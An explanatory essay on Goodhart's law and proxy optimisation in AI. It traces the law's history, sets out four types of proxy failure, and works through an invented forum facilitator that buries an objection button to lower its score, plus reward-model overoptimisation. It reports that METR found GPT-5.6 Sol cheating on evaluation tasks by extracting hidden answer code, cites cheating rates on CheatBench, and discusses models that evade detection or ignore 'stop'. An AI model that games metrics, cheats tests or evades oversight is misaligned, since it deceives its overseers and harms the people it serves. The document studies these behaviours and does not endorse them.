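# Goodhart's law and conflict-minimising AI objectives: how optimising for agreement can suppress valued dissent

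## Goals, measures and the history of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a poorer guide to a goal once people adopt it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and adviser to the Bank of England, who made a half-joking remark about the money supply in 1975. Other scholars applied the remark to examinations, university audits and public policy in general. The law matters to artificial intelligence because developers commonly train a system to raise a chosen number. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, argue that how much the problem matters depends on how much power goes into raising the number, and AI adds to that power.

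An employer, a platform or a public body can reasonably want an AI system that reduces conflict among the people who use it. Conflict is hard to observe, but objections, complaints and hostile replies are easy to count, so the system may be given the target of reducing that count. It can do this by helping people settle their differences or by making it harder for them to speak up.

### An invented case: the staff forum

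Suppose a company of a few hundred people has an online forum where managers post proposals and staff discuss them before a decision. An AI facilitator writes the opening summary, orders the comments, answers questions and closes the thread. Any employee can press a button to file a formal objection. The managers want faults in proposals to be found in time and disputes to end fairly. They have no way to measure this, so they score the facilitator on how few objections the forum records.

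This choice is defensible. In the year before the scoring began, most threads with few objections had a proposal that was sound or that someone had fixed early, so a low count was evidence of a good proposal.

The managers have a goal, G, and a proxy for it, M, which they can measure and reward. Here M is minus the number of objections on record, so a higher M means a quieter forum. To put both on one scale, let G be minus the number of staff who still object when the thread closes, whether or not they pressed the button. (The managers' real goal is wider than this, since some of the objectors will be right.) The discrepancy, ξ, in M = G + ξ is then the number of objections that people hold but have not filed. The company and the figures below are invented.

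| What the facilitator does | Staff who still object | Objections on record | M | G | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the thread alone | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 | 2 |
| Gets the proposal amended | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Moves the button three menus deep | 10 | 1 | −1 | −10 | 9 |

A facilitator that maximises M moves the button, because amending the proposal would score one point less. Moving the button changes nobody's mind and leaves the staff exactly as unhappy as if the facilitator had done nothing. Amending the proposal would have served them far better.

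Optimisation pressure, written β, is the strength of the push towards a high M. It is low if the managers glance at the count once a year, and high if a training process adjusts the facilitator thousands of times to improve its score. In the simplest model Manheim and Garrabrant use, a "regulator" cannot act on G directly, so it permits only states of the world where M reaches some threshold c. Raising c raises the pressure. In the forum, a threshold of −8 permits all three actions, a threshold of −2 rules out leaving the thread alone, and a threshold of −1 permits only the buried button.

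A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link with the goal it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such effects to four mechanisms, ranging from selecting cases whose proxy scores are high by chance to manipulation by people with their own aims.

### How a score steers a recommender or a language model

The facilitator in the forum could get its score in several ways, and two are common enough in real systems to need explaining.

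A recommender system decides which posts, videos or comments a person sees first. For each item, a model trained on records of past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or report it. The operator gives each of those actions a positive or negative weight. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results and puts the item with the highest total on top. Suppose a like counts 1 and an angry reply counts −5 (invented weights). A comment with a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of an angry reply scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A comment with a 40% chance of a like and a 10% chance of an angry reply scores 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 and ranks lower, although more readers would have liked it. The operator expresses the goal only through the choice of actions to predict and the weights given to them. A facilitator that ranked comments lower the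 more likely they were to lead a reader to file an objection would put a comment that points out a serious flaw at the bottom.

Language models need a different method, because developers have no button press to show that an answer was good. Developers instead show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. They usually fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage, so they need not look at each new answer.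 Its score is a proxy for the raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for what the developer wanted from an answer.

If such training goes far enough, the language model can start producing kinds of text that the raters never saw and that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty from the score, based on how far the model has moved from the starting model. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. If the penalty per unit of divergence is 1/β, the best that training can achieve is to give each answer y a probability proportional to p₀(y)·e^(βM(y)), where p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and M(y) is its score. The starting model is unchanged when β is zero, and probability concentrates on the highest-scoring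 answer as β grows.

If the facilitator in the table starts out equally likely to take any of the three courses, then at β = 2 it moves the button about 88% of the time and gets the proposal amended about 12% of the time. A stronger penalty (a lower β) makes it move the button less often. But the penalty contains no information about G. It keeps the facilitator close to its starting behaviour, good and bad, and at a low enough β the facilitator will hardly favour amending proposals over leaving them alone.

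### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, studied how to tell whether a public programme works. In *Reforms as experiments*, Campbell (1969) wrote that officials usually promise more than their means allow, so most prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. Vague evidence and the lack of a proper comparison help them by softening criticism when a programme fails. In May 1974 he took a paper on evaluation to a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, and a version of it was published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976).

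According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative social indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator become, and the more apt the indicator becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", in the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant quote. The law covers any social statistic that feeds into decisions, and everyone with an interest in those decisions.

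Campbell defended experiments and measurement against colleagues who wanted to replace them with observation alone. But he also wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of programme staff, clients, families and neighbours. Where these contradicted the figures, he held that evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understood why the two differed. In the staff forum, that would mean asking people in private what they thought of a proposal that had drawn no objections.

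Jeff Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart, with formulations going back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also puts Campbell first and treats the two discoveries as independent. The dates favour Campbell, since Goodhart did not present his law until 1975. But Campbell's 1969 remark about officials and their evaluations is better read as a related idea than as a statement of the law, and the two men were in any case making different claims.

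Goodhart's claim came out of a forecasting failure that was partly his own. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England asked him to find out whether it could predict how much money people would hold from their incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broad measure (£M3) that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank came to prefer £M3, largely because its staff could trace changes in it to particular sources of credit. If interest rates moved the demand for money predictably, the Bank could give up its direct limits on lending, so it did in 1971, after long discussions with the Treasury.

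In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation had broken down within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart put much of the blame on the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Such transactions increase £M3 without anyone buying anything. M1 meanwhile continued to behave as the equation predicted. The Bank's economists had to revisit work that one of them had called a useful guide for monetary policy, and Hacche re-examined it using the newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

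The pattern across countries struck Goodhart more than the British failure did. Equations of this sort broke down in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The law concerns statistical relationships and the authorities who try to use them for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short first-person reference entry, he calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

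Goodhart concedes that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust would have disturbed these relationships anyway, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the chosen aggregates compared with the others. Central banks may have picked the aggregate with the most stable record, and part of that stability may have been luck. But losing that luck would only bring the chosen aggregate back to the level of its rivals, whereas Goodhart reported that it became the worst of them. A later Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, cites a 1985 study by Andersen, which similarly found that in each of a range of developed economies, the aggregate that policy targeted behaved differently from the rest. The evidence is respectable, though it concerns one kind of statistic over a short and turbulent period.

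In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published the argument now known as the Lucas critique. The coefficients in a forecasting model reflect how people behaved under the policies in force when the data were collected. A new policy gives people new reasons to act, so the old coefficients cannot predict its results. This can happen without anyone cheating, as when a household saves more because the rules on savings have changed. Lucas suggested that forecasters instead model the aims and constraints that people act on, in the hope that these do not change with the policy. His argument applies to anyone who uses past correlations to choose among policies.

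Goodhart thinks that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but also covers the behaviour of the authorities. Once they have announced a target, they have an incentive to show that they met it. According to *Goodhart's law*, they may therefore change their own behaviour, or refrain from acting when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome. Similarly, managers who have boasted that their forum is quiet have little reason to investigate why the button disappeared.

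### Hoskin, Strathern and the famous sentence

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and ranked it among the overriding laws of the age. He applied it to accountability rather than monetary policy. He regarded accountability as a modern invention, distinct from responsibility, the duty to answer for what is in one's charge. In his view, the decay of measures was an inevitable by-product of that invention, so it concerns anyone whose work other people assess by numbers.

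The following year Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, applied the idea to British universities, whose teaching, research and administration faced growing national scrutiny. Her immediate example was examination results. Once everybody expects students to get an upper second-class degree, such a degree reveals less about the student who has it. McIntyre (2000), on a web page about the law's history, credits Strathern with the shorter, more general version and notes her debt to Hoskin. Goodhart's own entry also describes that version as her restatement.

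The rewording changed Goodhart's claim. He had written about a regularity, a relationship between two quantities that an economist can estimate and test. Hoskin and Strathern wrote about whether a measure is good or bad, which is easier to understand but harder to check. They also dropped the hedge in "will tend to collapse". Hoskin wrote "every measure" and Strathern wrote "ceases". Goodhart dropped it too in his 1997 memoir, which says that any regularity a government tries to rely on for control "will collapse".

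Some later definitions go further still. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers interested in open scholarship, describes the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Goodhart and Strathern wrote only about measures that people use for control or as targets, so their statements don't cover a count of objections that is logged but affects nobody's prospects.

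### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Goodhart's law may mean that a correlation weakens, that people game the measure, or that the goal itself is less well met. Each claim can be true without the others, and different evidence would count against each.

Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about correlation, so a counterexample would be a measure that still tracks its goal as closely as before under heavy pressure. In the forum, the company would score the facilitator for two years, survey the staff anonymously throughout, and find that recorded objections still rose and fell with the objections people held. One such case would refute Hoskin's "every measure", but refuting Goodhart's "tend to" would take a long run of them, or evidence that measures nobody targets decay just as fast. The answer can also depend on which correlation is tested. The British equation linking £M3 to incomes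 and interest rates broke down, yet Goodhart notes that £M3 surged and then fell before inflation did the same, and most British monetarists took this as proof that broad money was the right measure to watch after all.

The first half of Campbell's law is a claim about gaming, that people who can raise a number without serving the goal will do so. A counterexample would be a group of people who could easily improve their score, would gain by it, and know this, but do not do it. Even if such a group were found, the correlation between the measure and the goal could still weaken, because this can happen without any gaming. For example, a company that runs a hundred forums and holds up the quietest as a model is partly rewarding luck, even if nobody in any of them has gamed the measure. Gaming by a few people also does not always make a measure useless. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that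 if a teacher alters only some of the grades, the grades are still of some use.

The most serious of the three claims is that the goal suffers. It appears in the second half of Campbell's statement, but not in Goodhart's or Strathern's. Refuting it in a given case requires showing that the outcome improved or held steady after the measure became a target, whatever happened to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how this can happen. If scores on two tests are correlated and a teacher then trains the pupils in test-taking generally, the scores will probably correlate less than before, but that doesn't show whether the pupils are worse off. The same could happen in the forum. Suppose that the facilitator gets every proposal amended and also makes the button hard to find. The count is now zero in every thread and worthless as a measure, but the staff are better off, because only two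 to five people object in each thread, where ten did before.

The reverse can also happen, and it is harder to notice. Suppose 4, 8 and 12 people object in three forums, and 3, 7 and 11 of them file their objections. After a year of scoring, 6, 10 and 14 people object, but only 1, 5 and 9 file. Every forum now has more unhappy people and a better score. The correlation between objections held and objections filed is perfect in both years, because each forum gained two objectors and lost two filings. An analyst who tested the count by its correlation with staff opinion would therefore approve it both times.

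Critics of AI systems that minimise conflict usually make this last kind of complaint. They say that people end up worse off, with disagreements they still hold but can no longer voice to any effect. This is a much stronger claim than that the conflict count has become uninformative. The complaint is therefore closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's, and supporting it requires evidence about G that does not come from the count.

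## Four ways a measure comes apart from its goal

Some forums are quiet by luck, and others because someone has made it harder to object. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such cases into four types. Regressional and extremal effects can arise when a regulator only chooses among states of the world by their score. In a causal effect, the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal, while in an adversarial effect, someone with different aims breaks it.

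### Regressional effects and the optimiser's curse

Any imperfect measure contains error, so selecting for a high score partly selects for error that raises the score. The forum's M = G + ξ is a simple model of this, with ξ drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose a company runs many forums and records how far each one departs from the average, so that G, ξ and M all have a mean of zero. A forum with M = 4 has four fewer recorded objections than average. Part of that gap comes from contented staff, and part comes from accidents, such as a likely objector being on holiday.

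If G is also normal and independent of ξ, the expected goal at a score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the expected goal at M = 4 is 2. The company should expect this forum to have two fewer unhappy people than average and two more unfiled objections. If ξ had three times the variance of G, the expected goal would be only 1.

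Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, because the expected goal keeps rising with M, so the forum with the highest score still has the highest expected goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against reward models, concludes that if the goal falls while the proxy rises, either another Goodhart effect is at work or the errors violate the assumptions behind this result. Heavy-tailed errors can violate them, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that such errors can make M and G negatively correlated among the highest scores.

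Whether the mild case counts as Goodhart's law is debatable. The regularity that Goodhart wrote about partly collapses, because the correlation between M and G is weaker among the selected forums. With equal variances, it is about 0.71 across all forums and about 0.38 within the top tenth. But each extra point of M still goes with half a point of G on average at the top of the range, as it does elsewhere, and nobody is worse off.

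Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse. Suppose the company tries out three equally good facilitators, and the error in each trial has a standard deviation of one. The one that looks best will appear, on average, 0.85 better than it is, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*. With 30 candidates the overstatement grows to about two standard deviations, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from a textbook. The overstatement shrinks when the candidates really differ. If the true values of the three facilitators lie one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 and the company picks the best one 73% of the time. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

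The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one had reason to expect before the trial. The formula above does this when it cuts a score of 4 to an expected goal of 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, point out that this removes the predictable disappointment but doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, because M contains no more information than before. The calculation is also often intractable, and it helps only if the prior is accurate. Managers who underestimate how much the number of unfiled objections varies between forums, for example, will correct too little.

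### Extremal effects

An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its link with the goal. If objections in a forum fall from 40 to 20, that may well show better management, but a fall to zero may mean that people have stopped speaking. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and they warn that the problem may not show under weak optimisation.

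Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, one relationship holds throughout, but the regulator's model of it is too simple. As an invented example, suppose people become more reluctant to file objections as fewer of their colleagues do, so that when N objections are recorded, (40 − N)²/50 go unfiled. The company has only seen counts between 20 and 40, and it draws a straight line between the points at those two counts.

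| Objections on record | Staff who object, by the straight line | Staff who really object |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 34 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 22 | 28 |
| 0 | 16 | 32 |

The line's predictions are off by at most two people within the observed range, but by 16 when the count is zero. As the count falls from 40 to 20, the number of unhappy people falls by 12, but it rises by four as the count falls from 20 to zero.

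Enough careful data from the busy threads could have revealed that curve, but not a change of regime, where a different relationship takes over beyond some point. Suppose two people stay silent in a thread with four or more objections, but 15 stay silent when there are fewer than four, because each objector is then easy to single out. Then G = M − 2 when M is at most −4, and G = M − 15 above that. Going from four recorded objections to none raises M by 4 but lowers G from −6 to −15. Manheim and Garrabrant's physical example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so someone who has learned it correctly near the ground will still get it wrong higher up.

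*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how a reward model may learn that length is always good if longer answers were always better in its training data. A language model trained on its scores may then write very long answers to people who would prefer short ones. The researchers report seeing this in other experiments. A reward model for calm discussion could go wrong in the same way if its examples all came from forums where a low count meant that people were satisfied.

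### Causal effects

Unlike managers who only pick out the quiet forums, a facilitator changes the forums. That change can break the link between the count and the goal, even when the regulator understands the original relationship perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, but enough windmills in one area will alter the wind. They distinguish three kinds of intervention.

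A shared-cause intervention changes something that affects both proxy and goal. For example, vague wording makes more people oppose a proposal and also leads people to file objections just to get an explanation. If the facilitator rewrites every proposal clearly, both opposition and objections fall. But clarity no longer varies between threads, so it no longer makes the two rise and fall together. Differences in the objection count are then a weaker guide to staff opinion, and reducing the count further may do little good or even some harm.

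An intermediary intervention acts on a step between the goal and the proxy. The forum records an objection only if the employee completes a form. If the facilitator lengthens the form until nobody finishes it, the recorded count is zero whether two people object or fifty. The buried button works the same way, although one of the ten objectors still found it.

Metric manipulation means changing the proxy directly. The facilitator might delete objections from the record or relabel them as comments. An auditor who compared the submitted forms with the record would catch this. The same auditor would find nothing wrong with the long form, because every completed objection is on the record, so someone would have to ask the staff to detect that problem.

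Managers who misunderstand what causes a result can draw the wrong lesson from it, even if they never intervene. If they forget that half the staff are away in August, they will treat the August threads as examples to follow. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a larger regressional effect or an extremal one, depending on how the holidays affect the count.

### Adversarial effects

Suppose the company's directors adopt whichever proposals draw the fewest objections, and a manager knows this. The manager can exploit the rule without any reward from the directors. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial misalignment. In a simple model of one form, which they name after Campbell's law, the directors' measure is their goal plus an error, M_R = G_R + X, and the manager's measure is M_A = G_A · X.

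Let X be the number of unfiled objections in a thread minus the average, and let G_A be how much the manager wants a proposal to pass, which is negative if the manager wants it to fail. The manager gets a high M_A by posting favoured proposals where people rarely file objections and disliked ones where people file them freely. If X averages zero, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated across all threads. But the directors keep the threads with few recorded objections, where X tends to be high, and among those threads G_A and M_A rise together. The directors are therefore partly choosing what the manager wants, though they think they are choosing what the staff want.

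In a cobra effect, the regulator also gives the agent a motive to pursue the metric. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical, about a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, some people bred cobras to collect the bounty, and there were soon more cobras than before. In the model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals.

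If the directors pay managers for low counts of objections, a manager may start giving the worst shifts to people who object. Shifts had never depended on objections before, so the directors' past data would not reveal this risk. This is a normal cobra effect, in which the agent changes a cause that the regulator had overlooked. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent merely selects, for example by posting only proposals that nobody will mind. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the analysis to systems of many agents and adds failures that can occur without ill will, such as accidental steering and poor coordination.

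The adversary can also be the AI system being tested. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its models as too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and cautioned that its results might not hold for models that could. By June 2026, cheating by a model had become a practical problem for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in its pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

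METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines this as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

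If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, well beyond the range its tasks can reliably measure. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks have no data left. METR considers none of these a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

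METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Campbell would have approved of checking a suspect figure against other evidence, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer tasks. These may extend the range it can measure, but testers still have to decide how to score a task on which the model cheated.

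Models other than Sol also cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. But METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Managers have a similar reason to be wary when a forum suddenly falls silent, since people may have learned to hide their disagreement.

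### Goodhart's curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. A powerful system that searches a huge range of actions for the highest score on the measure M will tend to settle on actions where M overstates the goal G, even if M is right on average. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because overstated scores are unusually common among very high scores.

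The curse also biases selection towards the options the designers understand least. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who chooses the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. In the forum, the managers may know fairly well how staff react to an amended proposal, but have little idea what happens if the facilitator moves the discussion into private chats. A search for the best estimated result will therefore tend to pick the private chats. A stronger optimiser makes this worse, because it considers more options and finds smaller errors.

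Arbital argues that a system can still go wrong if it treats M as an uncertain estimate of G and keeps learning from what people do and say, because the designers must still define what it is learning about, and optimisation will find the errors in that definition too. Suppose the definition refers to human brains in a way that makes heroin what they want most. While the system is still unsure about brains, it treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence. Once it has studied them thoroughly, it learns nothing from the shout and carries on. By this argument, a facilitator could come to ignore objections even if no one had rewarded it for silence.

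Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and it cites the normal model as a case where choosing the highest M is still the best way to get a high G. It offers an asymmetry as a clue to those conditions. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but a system that maximised smiles could score far higher by making tiny molecular smiley faces, which involve very little happiness.

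The staff forum has the same asymmetry, because a facilitator that pursued the goal would also do well on the count, while one that pursued the count would do nothing for the staff. The curse is therefore a serious worry when a system has many ways to raise its score and the highest-scoring one is not the best for people. It is much less worrying when the errors are small and well-behaved.

### Overlaps between the types

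The types often occur together, and the right label can depend on who counts as the regulator. A teacher who alters grades commits metric manipulation if the teacher is the regulator, but Manheim and Garrabrant treat the case as adversarial if the teacher works under a regulator. The buried button is likewise a causal effect if the facilitator is simply the managers' tool, but an adversarial one if the facilitator is an agent that aims at a low count for its own sake.

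Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the types tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation power grows: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A company that has corrected its forum scores for luck may therefore have dealt with only the first type. The order can't be strict, because hiding a button or frightening an employee takes very little optimisation power.

Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed, because none of those earlier ideas was formally stated. They link Campbell's law most closely to adversarial misalignment. Goodhart's own case seems to combine three of the types. The effect of the 1971 reform was causal, the effect of borrowers redepositing their loans was close to adversarial, and any decline in £M3's record because earlier luck ran out was regressional.

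## When further optimisation does harm

A regressional effect makes results disappointing, but a higher score still brings some benefit on average. Optimisation does harm when a higher score goes with a worse outcome. Whether that happens depends largely on how common very large errors are and whether they occur where the outcome is bad.

### Light and heavy tails

An error ξ has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so that e^(tx) · P(ξ > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, while power laws, in which P(ξ > x) shrinks like 1/x³ or another negative power of x, have heavy tails.

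If the error ξ is exponential with a mean of 1, errors above 10 average 11 and errors above 100 average 101. If instead P(ξ > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1, errors above 10 average 15 and errors above 100 average 150. With a heavy tail, a very high score is therefore more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good outcome plus a moderate error.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, analyses selection for a high M = G + ξ when the error ξ is independent of the goal G. Suppose G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so that choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. If the error is exponential and only states with M above a threshold are selected, raising the threshold increases the expected goal until the threshold reaches 1. Beyond that, raising it cuts the chances of good and bad states by the same factor, so the expected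 goal stays constant, at about 0.9 if the error averages 0.1.

With a power-law error, the expected goal rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Using the 1/x³ tail, a state with G = 1 is eight times as likely as a state with G = 0 to pass a threshold of 2. At a threshold of 10 it is only 1.37 times as likely, and at 100 the ratio is 1.03. Extreme selection barely depends on G, so the expected goal falls back towards 0.5. It doesn't fall below 0.5, so the company has wasted its selection effort but done no worse than choosing at random.

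If the goal also has a power-law tail, the correlation between M and G among the highest scores approaches 1 when the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, and turns negative when the error's tail is heavier.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the bounded case with power-law errors. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than the top half by M can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too strict for normally distributed errors.

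Optimisation can do much more harm when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but has a heavier tail where G is worse. Selecting for M then drives the expected value of G towards minus infinity, because the largest errors occur where G is worst. In the staff forum, the number of unfiled objections could well vary most in teams that fear their managers, and those teams may also be the unhappiest.

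They also simulate a recommender whose suggestions gradually shape a user's taste, an influence the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, which many developers would find reassuring. But the setting that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while another setting scores 56,539. The researchers don't treat such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that choosing the setting with the highest measure can give a very bad result even when the measure and the goal are well correlated overall.

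### Four outcomes

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and distinguishes four outcomes by what happens as the threshold on M rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among the highest scores | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
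| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The 2024 paper and the 2025 definitions use the word "strong" differently. The 2024 paper uses it for a negative correlation between M and G at the top, which includes the case of a bounded goal with a power-law error. By the 2025 definitions, that case is only weak, because the expected goal ends at its average, not its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first treat G and ξ as jointly normal, with any covariance between them. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

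m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive and therefore the outcome benign. From this they conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

That conclusion relies on the assumption about variances, which a forum could easily violate. Suppose Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and Cov(G, ξ) = −1.5, so that unhappier forums also have many more unfiled objections. The same formula now gives −m/4. A forum with four fewer recorded objections than average would have, on average, one more unhappy person and five more unfiled objections. This harm occurs without a heavy tail, because fear suppresses objections faster than growing unhappiness produces them.

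In their heavy-tailed example, the error ξ depends directly on the goal G. G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and ξ tends to be larger when G is smaller. Overall, P(ξ > x) = (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. They prove that the expected goal shrinks like (η/m)^(b−1) as m grows. At η = 1, b = 3 and m = 10, this comes to about 0.01.

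The formula holds only in the limit, though, and m = 10 is not far enough out. Integrating the model directly gives these values:

| Threshold m | Expected goal | (η/m)^(b−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

At m = 10, a few states still score highly because G is large, which raises the average. But the expected goal eventually falls to zero, its minimum. Moderate selection nearly doubles it first, so a designer who tested the proxy only up to m = 4 would have good reason to continue.

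Oddly, a lighter tail makes the goal collapse faster in this model, because of the particular way large errors are associated with small values of G. The example proves that such a collapse is possible, but how often real proxies have this structure is an empirical question.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who add a KL penalty hope that the reward model is still accurate close to the starting model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a small KL divergence from the starting model may give no protection. If the starting distribution of scores has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any average score and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some other distribution reaches that average within that limit. They extend the result to language models, where the score depends only on the finished text.

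The proof works by making a very rare, very high-scoring answer slightly less rare. Suppose a reward model scores a facilitator's messages for calm, with no maximum score, and the starting model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Training raises that probability to 10/t and leaves the model otherwise unchanged.

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
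|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | About 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | About 15 | 0.0003 |

The gain stays the same while the penalty falls almost to zero. With an exponential tail, where the starting probability is e^(−t), the gain and the penalty from the same change are both about 10 at either threshold.

If G has a light tail, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly, so almost all of the gain in the first case is error. The facilitator would behave normally nearly all the time and occasionally produce a bizarre message that the reward model scores as extremely calm.

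Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", a strong word for doing no better than the starting model. They also acknowledge that other kinds of policy can score highly. Training might well find one of those, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow, possibly with some real improvement. The theorem shows that improvement isn't guaranteed, but it can't be used to predict what a given training run will do.

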